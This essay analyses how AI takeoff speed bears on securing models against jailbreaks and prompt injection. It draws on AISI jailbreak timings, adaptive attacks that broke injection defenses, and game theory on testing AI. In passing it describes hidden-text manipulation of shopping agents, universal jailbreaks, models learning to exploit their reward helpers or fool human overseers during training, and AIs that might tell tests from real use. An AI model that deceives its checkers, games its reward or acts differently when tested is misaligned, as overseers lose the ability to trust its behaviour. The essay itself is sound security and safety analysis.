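| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a detector from a secret task | Succeeded in every case tested |

Some of these defenses had looked nearly perfect in ordinary tests. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 per cent of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 per cent of the time. The defenses stopped attacks that were already in use but few others. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works, but the automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time even without that knowledge.

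On a selection of defenses and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on one defense, Spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that took. A defense that fails 95 per cent of the time under these conditions might still deter an attacker who has only a few hours. They think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The figures also can't be used to rank the defenses, since the tests differed from one to the next.

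A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a system has been hardened. This matters for takeoff speed because a developer in a hurry would be tempted to rely on fixed sets, which are quick and cheap to run but more likely to mislead. A proper test requires skilled people who have time to study the defense.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has specialists attack leading models and records how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. But the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart, roughly a fortyfold increase. The specialists broke the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, but they needed a new attack for the later one.

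UK AISI links the progress to new ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Companies can add all of these within months, which suggests that they can quickly make models harder to manipulate when they make it a priority.

The fortyfold figure covers only requests for help with biological weapons, though, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the AISI team he leads, Xander Davies said one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to a summary of the talk. Developers of downloadable models can't fix copies that other people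 already have.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well the models resisted attacks collected in the Agent Security Challenge, a large public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. If so, a takeoff won't make systems secure unless companies also work on defenses.

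Another fortyfold increase would have brought the time to about 280 hours. The 2026 figures are far lower, although they concern requests for help with hacking, an area where companies may have started work later. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably referring to the same test. According to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

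For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did break xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100, which implies that the weakest model broke for about $140 or less.

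AISI broke GPT-5.6 within hours when testing it before launch, and OpenAI then fixed what AISI had found. Those fixes may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol later withstood everything FAR.AI tried. AISI's specialists may also be more effective than the attacks FAR.AI ran. The $14,000 is best read as the least an attacker would have to spend using FAR.AI's methods, and a more skilled attacker might need less.

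Resistance to jailbreaks only helps while misusers can't get the same capability elsewhere. If only two of four similarly capable models have excellent safeguards, misusers may switch to one of the others.

OpenAI reports a further gain for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. In the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

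A model that refuses most requests in a test can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

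OpenAI says it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Checking old jailbreaks confirms that the company has fixed known weaknesses. The new attacks are closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend, but outsiders would need to repeat the testing to know how much harder Astra is to break.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers may never be able to train models to resist every prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be possible to prevent such attacks completely, and OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing inside the model strictly separates instructions from information. If these warnings are right, developers could make attacks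 rarer and less harmful but couldn't prevent them all, even in a very slow takeoff.

One way to make manipulation less harmful is to limit what the agent can do, using ordinary software that hidden text can't override. The customer who wants a kettle might require her agent to get her approval for anything over £40. The seller's hidden instruction may fool the agent as often as before, but the worst the agent can do without her approval is buy her a bad kettle for £40. The software could also make the agent choose its steps before it reads any product pages, so that nothing on those pages could add a new one. For the shop in the earlier example, it would be even simpler never to give its assistant the discount codes.

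Such limits are attractive in a fast takeoff because they don't depend much on the model. A spending cap that works for one generation also works for the next, so developers could avoid some of the work that had to be repeated for each of the five model generations in the earlier example.

Limits make agents less useful. An agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little time, and AI can't make her read the requests faster. Limits also can't prevent manipulation within the range they permit, such as steering her to the worst kettle under £40. People seem willing to loosen them, too. UK AISI found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. A £40 cap protects a shopper well, but a company treasurer's agent might need permission to move millions to be useful.

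### How much of the work AI can do

In the time-needed formula, the share of hardening that AI can speed up matters more than how much AI speeds it up. Finding attacks looks like the easiest part to hand over to AI. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, and automated methods have improved since. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and then improved its safeguards against them.

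AI can apparently do some of the repairs too. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures. This supports the idea that AI can speed up safety work, but it is weaker evidence about manipulation, because attackers, unlike a fixed set of target failures, will look for another trick when one stops working. Several of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had done very well against the attacks their designers anticipated. A more convincing test would have new attackers, human and automated, try to get around the automated researchers' fixes.

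Checking the results is harder to automate. Developers often use an AI model to judge whether an attack has succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable and can be manipulated, so they checked every successful attack by hand. Outside testers can also fall behind the repairs. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. Faster repairs would make this worse unless the checks became faster too.

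AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. UK AISI measures this by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. That time grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months or faster. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the time was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased over time, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends.

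These tasks involve breaking into computers rather than fooling an AI model, but they affect how much damage a jailbroken model can do. If that damage grows in proportion to the length of the tasks, which is only a rough guess, developers have to halve the success rate of attacks on the model every time the length doubles to keep the expected damage constant.

Astra's nearly fivefold reduction in failures equals about 2.3 halvings. If task length doubled every eight months, the growing damage would cancel that gain after about 18 months. If it doubled every four months, the gain would last about nine months, and developers would need another improvement of the same size by then.

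## The argument that humans may deal with secure AI systems only for a limited period

A developer who can't finish hardening a system before release may finish later, perhaps with help from much more capable AI. People would then spend the first part of a takeoff with AI that they could easily fool. After that, they might have only a short time with AI that was hard to fool but still roughly their equal, before it became far more capable. They would get that time only if AI became hard to fool before it far surpassed them.

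### Three forecasts for robustness

In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. These estimates are subjective and use FAR.AI's low standard for robustness, which rules out only catastrophic exploits.

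A new algorithm could solve the problem early, although researchers have probably already tried the easy ideas. Robustness could also improve gradually along with capabilities. Image classifiers, for example, become more robust if developers first train them on a large, general set of pictures. FAR.AI also considered the possibility that attackers can fool current systems because those systems are less intelligent than they look. KataGo, for instance, can't count reliably. On this view, transformative AI is probably decades away, and many of the weaknesses will disappear once systems really understand what they are doing.

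That reasoning applies to long timelines. For short timelines, FAR.AI thought a solution unlikely within the next decade because the previous decade had brought so little progress. The 20 per cent therefore depends on timelines as well as on robustness research. Anyone who now expects transformative AI sooner than FAR.AI did in 2023 should probably move some of that 20 per cent to the later cases, unless they conclude from the recent progress against jailbreaks that the problem is easier than it looked.

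The main reason to expect a late solution is that the financial incentive to find one would grow as AI spreads. In 2023, few people were losing large sums because of AI's vulnerabilities. Once a large part of the world economy runs on vulnerable AI, spending on robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defense budget. AI could also make the research cheaper by doing some of it. But attackers would also have more money and better AI, so a late solution requires that defenders eventually gain a lasting advantage.

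FAR.AI cites cryptography as a precedent for such an advantage. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each broke many of the other's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, lasted until 1999, when codebreakers broke it largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, was introduced in 2001, and in 2023, after more than twenty years of attempts to break it, experts still believed it was secure. Some defenses are hard to discover but almost impossible to break once discovered.

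It is less clear that AI systems can have a defense like that. A cipher has one exactly defined job, to keep a message unreadable to anyone without the key. The shop assistant that holds discount codes has to distinguish a manager who has forgotten a code from a customer pretending to be that manager, and nobody can list every way of pretending in advance. Cryptographers also had decades to work, whereas the takeoffs in the earlier example last 9 to 36 months.

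FAR.AI argues that robustness might never come because progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. It would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but finds it very plausible that newer attacks would. Human intelligence doesn't seem to be enough for robustness either. Humans evolved among other people who tried to manipulate them, yet some cult members have given up their possessions, their liberty and even their lives. Perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings, such as tic-tac-toe, where a program can be unbeatable, but it is much harder to achieve in open-ended work. A system could instead learn to recognise attacks while in use, but attackers could then feed it misleading experience.

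### A vulnerable childhood

If robustness comes late, every AI system before then is vulnerable. FAR.AI compares this period to a "childhood" in which developers have to protect a system that can't yet protect itself. They could train it on computers with no connection to the outside world, or limit access to a short list of people. FAR.AI thinks this problem is difficult but solvable.

Such protection conflicts with wide deployment, which provides the developer's income. It could also make the childhood longer, because a few trusted users may never find the tricks that wide use would reveal.

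FAR.AI worries more about threats from inside. Developers use weaker AI systems as helpers to train and check stronger ones, and a stronger system may learn to exploit its helper. When a helper scores a new model's answers, training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly. Helpers sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so the model may learn to produce it. Disconnecting the computers from the internet doesn't solve this, because the helper has to interact with the model to check it. People can correct the helper if they notice in time, but systems can also learn to fool people during training. One system learned to look as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

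This makes it risky to rely on AI for most of the hardening. If AI helpers write the attacks, judge the results and approve the repairs, a system that has learned to pass their checks could appear secure long before it is.

### How the argument works

The idea that people will deal with secure AI only for a limited period doesn't seem to have a full published statement. Several writers have made parts of the case separately, so the argument has to be reconstructed:

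1. People can manipulate today's AI systems.
2. AI systems become secure late, and mostly with AI's help.
3. AI doesn't stay near human level for long before it becomes far more capable.
4. Once AI is far more capable than humans, people manipulating AI is no longer the main problem.

If all four are true, people deal with AI that is both secure and comparable to them only from the end of hardening to the end of the takeoff. In the case of the customer whose agent buys kettles, a seller can fool the agent with a line of hidden text before hardening. After hardening, he has to bargain with it honestly, and for a while the two are about equally good at bargaining. By the end of the takeoff, the agent is so much better at bargaining that the seller, rather than the customer, may need protection.

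There is strong evidence that people can manipulate today's AI systems, including in ordinary bargaining. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an experiment in which people negotiated the price of a car with agents based on language models. They reached a deal about 60 per cent of the time, and some found "hacking" techniques that exploited patterns in the agents' behavior. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) used an automated opponent that keeps any behavior that earns it more money, such as giving disguised instructions, asking questions that draw out private information or making false promises. Agents that had looked strong against fixed opponents became reliably exploitable against this one, which suggests that someone could cheat them through trial and error without knowing anything about AI security.

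The claim that systems become secure late is a forecast, and FAR.AI's essay gave it a probability below 50%. The essay also mentions that AI might help most if a system that is aligned but still easy to exploit could improve itself until it had fixed its own weaknesses.

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI is unlikely to be stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers. Human intelligence ran into limits that have nothing to do with intelligence as such. For example, a wider birth canal would have allowed larger brains but made it harder to walk upright. AI developers, by contrast, can sometimes add ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

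This is a good reason not to expect progress to stop at human level, but it doesn't show how long AI will take to go far beyond that level. In a discussion of *The Problem*, one participant considered a "3 year window" for working on near-human AI, which is as long as the slowest takeoff in the earlier example. They agreed that slower progress would give people a better chance of keeping such systems under control, but were pessimistic about plans to use the window for scientific breakthroughs that "save the day".

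The weakest of the four claims is that people will stop being the main problem. KataGo, a highly skilled Go program, lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat, which suggests that people may be able to fool a system far cleverer than they are. The claim is more plausible for a system with broad abilities that can study its own mistakes. It would be false if AI became far better than humans at science but a person could still trick it into emptying a bank account with a well-chosen sentence.

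### The length of the period

If hardening begins when the takeoff does, then:

secure period = takeoff length − time needed for hardening

If hardening takes longer than the takeoff, there is no period in which humans deal with secure AI systems. In the earlier invented example, hardening took about 11 months when AI did 60 per cent of the work ten times faster. That leaves 25 months in a 36-month takeoff, 7 months in an 18-month takeoff and none in a 9-month takeoff. The other figures from that example show how much the result depends on the amount of work and how much of it AI can do.

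| Time needed for hardening (all invented) | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 9-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 months (AI does 80% of the work) | 29 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| 11 months (AI does 60%) | 25 months | 7 months | None |
| 22.1 months (AI does 60%, five model generations) | 14 months | None | None |

A faster takeoff shortens the secure period more than proportionally. If takeoff lasts 18 months instead of 36, the secure period falls by 72 per cent, from 25 months to 7, because hardening the systems still takes 11 months.

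Takeoff speed determines whether humans get a period with secure AI systems only if developers solve robustness after the takeoff begins. If they solve it earlier, the whole takeoff is secure, and speed affects only whether that period lasts, say, three years or three weeks. If nobody ever solves robustness, even a thirty-year takeoff contains no secure period.

If transformative AI arrives at about the start of the takeoff, FAR.AI's estimates imply a probability of at most 45 per cent that takeoff speed could be decisive. The true figure would be lower, because a late solution might come decades after the takeoff has ended, when the takeoff's speed would no longer matter for this argument.

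In practice, whether robustness comes early or late is a matter of degree. If developers started the 11 months of hardening four months before the takeoff, they would finish seven months into it. A nine-month takeoff would then include a secure period of two months, whereas without the head start it would have none.

### The opposite window

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, has written that another window, in which AI is dangerous but people can still exploit its weaknesses, "might be quite short". He was replying to a reader of FAR.AI's essay who had pointed out that such weaknesses can be useful. If an AI had secretly broken into its developer's servers, for instance, testers might be able to jailbreak it into admitting this. Gleave agreed, but he expected transformative AI to improve itself until it was robust, provided that robustness can be solved in practice.

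His comment concerns the time before AI becomes secure, though it can be mistaken for the limited-period argument. The window he describes ends when hardening is complete and the secure period begins. Suppose that, in an 18-month takeoff, AI becomes dangerous enough to need these tests after 5 months. If hardening is complete after 11 months, testers have 6 months to trick the AI into revealing what it has done, and the secure period lasts 7 months. If hardening is complete after 14 months, testers have 9 months and the secure period lasts 4.

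Hardening protects the customer from the seller's hidden text, but it may also remove one of the ways testers can expose a misaligned system. Gleave still considered a few months of vulnerability useful as an early warning.

### Whether hardening would keep pace

The calculation above assumes that hardening takes 11 months however fast the takeoff is. This assumption favors the argument, but it is open to doubt because a faster takeoff might also speed up hardening. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, discusses a scenario in which nanobots and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around the sun) are emerging technologies by 2030. He argues that a world capable of this should also be able to widely install defenses against engineered pandemics, such as equipment that detects new viruses in real time. A world with nanobots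 would presumably have become more efficient in other ways too, even though many government offices still use pen and paper today.

Buterin writes about biological weapons, but the same reasoning could apply to hardening. If hardening always took 61 per cent of the takeoff, as it does when it takes 11 months out of 18, there would be a secure period at any takeoff speed. It would last 3.5 months in a nine-month takeoff and 14 months in a 36-month one.

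For this to happen, whatever speeds up AI would also have to speed up everything else. AI research is mostly done on computers, so it could accelerate for many months while customers, outside testers and managers work at their usual pace. In the invented example, 9.6 of the 11 months are spent on work that AI can't speed up. Buterin's argument is much more convincing for a takeoff that has already transformed industry than for one confined to a few laboratories.

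The same delays could slow AI's own progress. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one searching for productive actions. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast, because even an agent that chooses at random soon finds something useful. On a harder task, where 75 per cent of the possibilities are noise, it is 7.5 times as fast. The gap widens because the ordinary agent wastes so much time on bad ideas. The superintelligent agent takes slightly longer than before, needing 13 steps instead of 12.

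In the physical world, each of those steps may be an experiment that needs special equipment and can't be rushed. A very intelligent AI can choose better experiments, but it still has to wait for cells to divide. If becoming far superhuman requires new physical technology, the paper argues, supporters of a fast takeoff have to explain how AI could complete all the necessary tests so quickly. A slower takeoff would lengthen the period in which people deal with secure AI systems.

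How much slow experiments would prolong this period depends on which abilities matter. An AI doesn't need a new laboratory to get better at writing code or recognising a con. It could become far better than any human at bargaining and persuasion while the need for experiments still held up its progress in engineering. People who bargain with AI systems would then lose their equal footing early in the takeoff, even if human engineers kept theirs for years.

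### Weaker models that stay in use

The argument describes AI as a single system that becomes secure and then superhuman, but people keep using older and cheaper models after better ones appear. A shop doesn't need a superintelligent system to answer questions about delivery, for example. People might therefore deal with AI systems of about human ability for decades after the most advanced systems surpass human abilities.

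Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that developers might deliberately make secure models of roughly human ability. Making a classifier more robust tends to make it less accurate. DensePure, for example, labelled 84 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, an accuracy that classifiers with no special defenses had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI calls this loss a "robustness tax" and suggests that developers could offset it by building a system more capable than they need and giving up some of the extra capability for robustness. If the tradeoff is similar for other kinds of AI, a developer with a far superhuman model might be able to offer a secure one of roughly human ability, and customers might prefer it for jobs where security matters more than capability.

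This is a serious problem for the claim that people will have secure and comparable AI only for a limited time. It doesn't defeat the claim, because a weak model would have to withstand attackers with much stronger models. A system that was secure against everyone in month 11 of the takeoff might not be secure in month 20 against someone who can rent far more capable AI. Its developer could protect it by having a stronger model check its inputs or by limiting what it is allowed to do, and secure and comparable AI could then remain available indefinitely. Without such protection, old models would probably become easier to manipulate every month.

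### Advisers and attackers with AI

People won't have to face superhuman AI alone. A seller who can't keep up with a customer's AI agent can get an agent of his own, much as people with no legal training hire lawyers. If both agents are equally capable, the seller and the customer are on equal terms again, even long after the takeoff has ended. The argument therefore shows only that people may have a limited time in which they can deal with secure AI unaided.

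A seller who uses an AI adviser still has to know that the adviser is working for him and that the other side's adviser can't manipulate it. He can't check this by watching the negotiation, because both advisers are too capable for him to follow. FAR.AI has a very similar worry about the helpers that developers use to train and check AI. Relying on advisers also makes the consequences of late hardening worse, because people whose adviser has known weaknesses may do worse than people who negotiate badly for themselves.

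Attackers will also have AI, so AI systems may never become permanently secure. The Data Encryption Standard resisted codebreakers for 24 years, but during a takeoff a comparable defense might last only until the next model generation. In that case, the formula gives the longest possible secure period rather than the expected one. For example, AI systems could be secure for four months, until a new method of attack appears, and then for another two months after the repair.

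The claim that human manipulation stops mattering also looks weaker if people can use AI themselves. Even if a person with no tools could not fool a far superhuman system, a person with an equally capable AI might. Manipulation would then continue, with AI systems doing most of it on behalf of people, companies and states.

FAR.AI considers what could follow if such attacks always remained possible, and none of the outcomes it describes resembles people dealing on equal terms with secure AI. States might refrain from attacking one another's AI for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do, but this works less well for attacks on computers, which are harder to trace and which many more groups can carry out. AI systems might instead agree not to exploit one another and modify themselves so that they can't, although proving they had done so could be difficult. Or one system might get far enough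 ahead to defend itself against all the others, which would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. If the groups able to build advanced AI saw such conflict coming, they might join together to build a single system that balanced their wishes. This would be unprecedented, but FAR.AI points out that the Baruch Plan proposed giving the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology.

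### Dealing with an AI that someone can copy

The research closest to this argument is in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that an AI agent can face situations that people rarely do. Someone can run several copies of it, erase its memory or read its source code. If a simulated test is realistic enough, the AI can't tell it from a real negotiation.

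Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out when tests like this help people trust an AI. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI is honest, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and turns the assistant down, so neither gains anything.

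Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer run the AI in isolation and find out what it will do. This makes a better outcome possible. Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. (The old outcome, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away, is also still possible.)

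Some cheating remains because Alice is tempted to skip the $7,000 test. If she could commit to testing every time, perhaps by paying the programmer in advance, Bobble would have no reason to cheat. She would then gain $18,000, her $25,000 share minus the cost of the test.

Being able to test an AI doesn't always benefit both sides. Kovařík and colleagues show that when one side's gain is the other's loss, only the side that runs the test benefits. For example, a seller who could run a copy of a customer's agent might discover the highest price the agent would pay. Testing can even make both sides worse off if they would cooperate only when the AI can keep something private.

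These results also assume that the test reveals exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers AI that makes some choices at random, so a test reveals only how likely each choice is. Testing can still increase cooperation in some games, for instance when the human can trust the AI partially, as Alice might by entrusting it with only part of her savings. But testing doesn't help if the AI sees the human's move before making its own. Working out whether testing helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for large games.

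None of this work claims that people will deal with secure AI only for a limited time, but it does suggest why such a time would be valuable. The test that Alice pays for is useful only if the AI can't recognise it, or can't act differently when it does. That is easier to arrange with an AI about as capable as her programmer than with a far more capable one that notices every small difference between the test and a real account. The AI also has to be secure, because honest behavior in the test proves little if a stranger can later persuade the AI to send him Alice's savings. This kind of test is therefore most useful between the end of hardening and the end of the takeoff.

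### What the argument would change in practice

If the argument is right, developers should start hardening as early as they can, even on systems they will soon replace. Finishing three months sooner would extend the secure period in an 18-month takeoff from 7 months to 10. Slowing AI development would also extend it, but only if hardening continued. Pausing both for six months would not change the length of the secure period.

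Governments would have to consider which decisions to make during the period when people can still judge AI's advice for themselves and strangers can't easily corrupt it. Rules about who may control far superhuman systems are an obvious candidate, since officials would want AI's help in writing them. An agreement that took two years to negotiate would just fit into the 25 months of the slow example. In the middle example, where the period lasts only 7 months, negotiators would have to begin while their AI advisers were still easy to manipulate, and would need to check the advice in other ways.

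It would also be unwise to build lasting institutions on the assumption that people and AI are evenly matched. For example, a rule that a human inspector must question an AI before a bank can use it might work well for a year and then become a formality. After that, the bank's customers would need other protection, such as independent AI systems that check the first one, along with a way to know that nobody has manipulated the checkers.

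In a fast takeoff, there may be no period when AI systems are secure. Developers would then need methods that work even when AI is vulnerable, such as spending limits, access for only a few users, and training methods that still produce a safe system when some of the AI systems helping with training fail. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about this fault-tolerant training than about further work on robustness, because far fewer people were working on it.

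## Whether a slow takeoff leads to more secure systems

A slow takeoff gives developers more time to harden their systems. It also means companies and the public use AI of intermediate ability for years before far more capable systems arrive. Supporters of a slow takeoff think this experience would make later systems safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, argues that a slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to solve the safety problem. But attackers would also gain experience during those years, and people would come to depend on systems that still had serious weaknesses.

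### Why industry might do much of the work

In a fast takeoff, AI causes little visible trouble until it is very dangerous. Most companies have no reason to prepare, so the few researchers who worry about catastrophe have to do most of the safety work in advance. In a slow takeoff, companies run into milder versions of the same problems in products they already sell. They fix many of these problems to keep their customers, and safety researchers can concentrate on the ones that companies are likely to neglect.

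Reward models are AI systems that score a new model's answers during training. In the discussion under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one participant expected new models to start exploiting reward models' mistakes early, since doing so doesn't take a clever model, and thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem.

As an argument about security in general, this needs four premises:

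1. Weaker early systems share the weaknesses of later ones.
2. Attacks on early systems happen in the open, and people notice them.
3. Customers and insurers pay for fixes.
4. The fixes carry over to stronger systems.

### Shared weaknesses

There is good evidence that weaknesses persist from one system to the next. Language models remain open to prompt injection, and Go programs built on different neural networks lost to the same ring attack. An adversary trained only against KataGo also won about 3 per cent of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Human professionals win even less often against these programs. A Go player on the research team then adapted the adversary's strategy by hand and, after a few games, was frequently beating Leela Zero.

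New abilities also bring weaknesses that earlier systems couldn't have had. For example, an attacker can't trick a chatbot into spending money if it has no access to any. Developers can learn from a simple shopping agent how hidden text fools a model, but they can't learn everything an attacker could do with an agent that has run a company's accounts for a year.

### Attacks that nobody notices

The shop will probably notice if hundreds of customers start using a staff discount code. But the woman whose agent bought an overpriced kettle may never find out that the seller tricked the agent, and the seller has no reason to tell her.

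Weaknesses in ordinary software can go unnoticed for years. *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, cites figures from the code-sharing platform GitHub showing that vulnerabilities in open-source projects went undetected for more than four years on average, and were then usually fixed in just over a month. If weaknesses in AI systems took as long to find, the average one would remain undetected for longer than a 36-month takeoff. Schneier explains that although anyone can examine open-source code, it's possible that nobody has. Similarly, an AI system may have millions of users without having been examined much for weaknesses.

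AI has probably made the four-year figure out of date for software. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) describes how Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding vulnerabilities that it gave access only to selected companies, which could use it to repair their own software. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable in ability, and the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But faster searching helps defenders only if they search before attackers do, and a tool that finds bugs in code won't necessarily find text that makes a language model misbehave.

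People who discover an AI vulnerability may also struggle to tell others about it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023) reported that experts at a July 2022 workshop discussed barriers to sharing accurate information about AI vulnerabilities. Researchers who find a vulnerability in ordinary software commonly tell its maintainers privately and often give them 90 days to fix it, which is 8 per cent of a 36-month takeoff but a third of a nine-month one. The vulnerability can also become public sooner. In one recent Linux case, an outsider saw a published code change, realised which vulnerability it fixed and announced the vulnerability.

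Companies tend to work on a problem until customers stop complaining, which fixes the failures customers can see but leaves the rest. A slow takeoff allows many rounds of this, so AI systems could look steadily more secure while their less visible weaknesses remain.

### Who pays for fixes

Customers will pay for a fix if they lose money without it and know why. A shop would pay for an AI assistant that kept its codes secret. A shopper might pay for a more secure agent but can't easily tell which one that is. When a jailbroken model helps someone attack a stranger, the loss falls on the stranger, who isn't a customer. Insurers could charge less for secure systems, but they need records of past losses to set prices, and nobody records manipulation they don't notice.

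Fixes are also less worthwhile in machine learning than in ordinary software. Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman warn in *Securing AI* (2022) that these fixes are often costly and only partly effective, and that vendors may decide not to make them.

The participant who expected commercial incentives to solve the reward-model problem assumed companies would keep collecting human feedback during training, so that people could correct the reward model's mistakes. Someone replied that collecting this feedback is unpleasant work, which companies seem to do as little of as possible, and predicted that training a model to exceed human ability would take much more feedback than training it to do something it had already learned from human examples. If so, the incentive would be weakest relative to the work required just when AI was becoming most capable.

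Companies sometimes invest heavily in security that few of their customers want. The clearest example is protection against requests for help with biological weapons, which brings no direct benefit to somebody who uses a chatbot to write emails. Public pressure, regulation and companies' own fears may therefore matter more than customer demand, and a slow takeoff gives all three more time to have an effect.

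### Fixes that last

Individual fixes often don't carry over to other AI systems, or even to new attacks on the same system. An engineer could make a self-driving car behave well with a thousand small patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and learn almost nothing that would help secure an AI accountant. KataGo's developer kept having to train the program against new variations of the ring attack.

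A developer who learns to train a weak model against attacks can use the same method on a stronger one. The method may even work better there, since *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) found that models trained this way were more robust the larger they were. But developers have to repeat the training for each generation of models, so a slow takeoff helps only if they use the extra time to do it.

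Like spending limits, repairs to the ordinary software around a model may last longest. They may also matter more than research papers suggest. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) compared the field to the study of code-breaking in the 1990s, when little was settled and new attacks were easy to publish. He expected attackers to get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software rather than the elaborate mathematical attacks described in papers. A slow takeoff would give companies years of experience with weak AI agents, and therefore time to fix that software.

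Institutions can last too. The customs for reporting software vulnerabilities have developed over 40 years and have often shortened the time between finding a vulnerability and fixing it, as Lohn and Hoffman note. AI developers can borrow from those customs, but 40 years is much longer than any takeoff discussed here. Even a slow takeoff is too fast if the necessary research and institutions take a year longer than the takeoff does. Every developer with a leading model also has to adopt both, because attackers can choose the least secure model.

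### What attackers learn in the same years

Attackers with little skill benefit most from a long period when vulnerable systems are widely used. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) calls this claim partly bravado, but thinks it illustrates how much skill an attack then required. Later, "script kiddies" who understood little about computers could use tools others had written, and the number of potential attackers grew.

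Attacks on AI could also spread from skilled attackers to unskilled ones. Today, specialists need hours to find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model, but once they publish it, anyone can use it. A slow takeoff lasting three years would give skilled attackers plenty of time to write tools and unskilled ones plenty of time to get them. If takeoff lasted a few weeks, most criminals would hardly have begun attacking AI systems before it ended.

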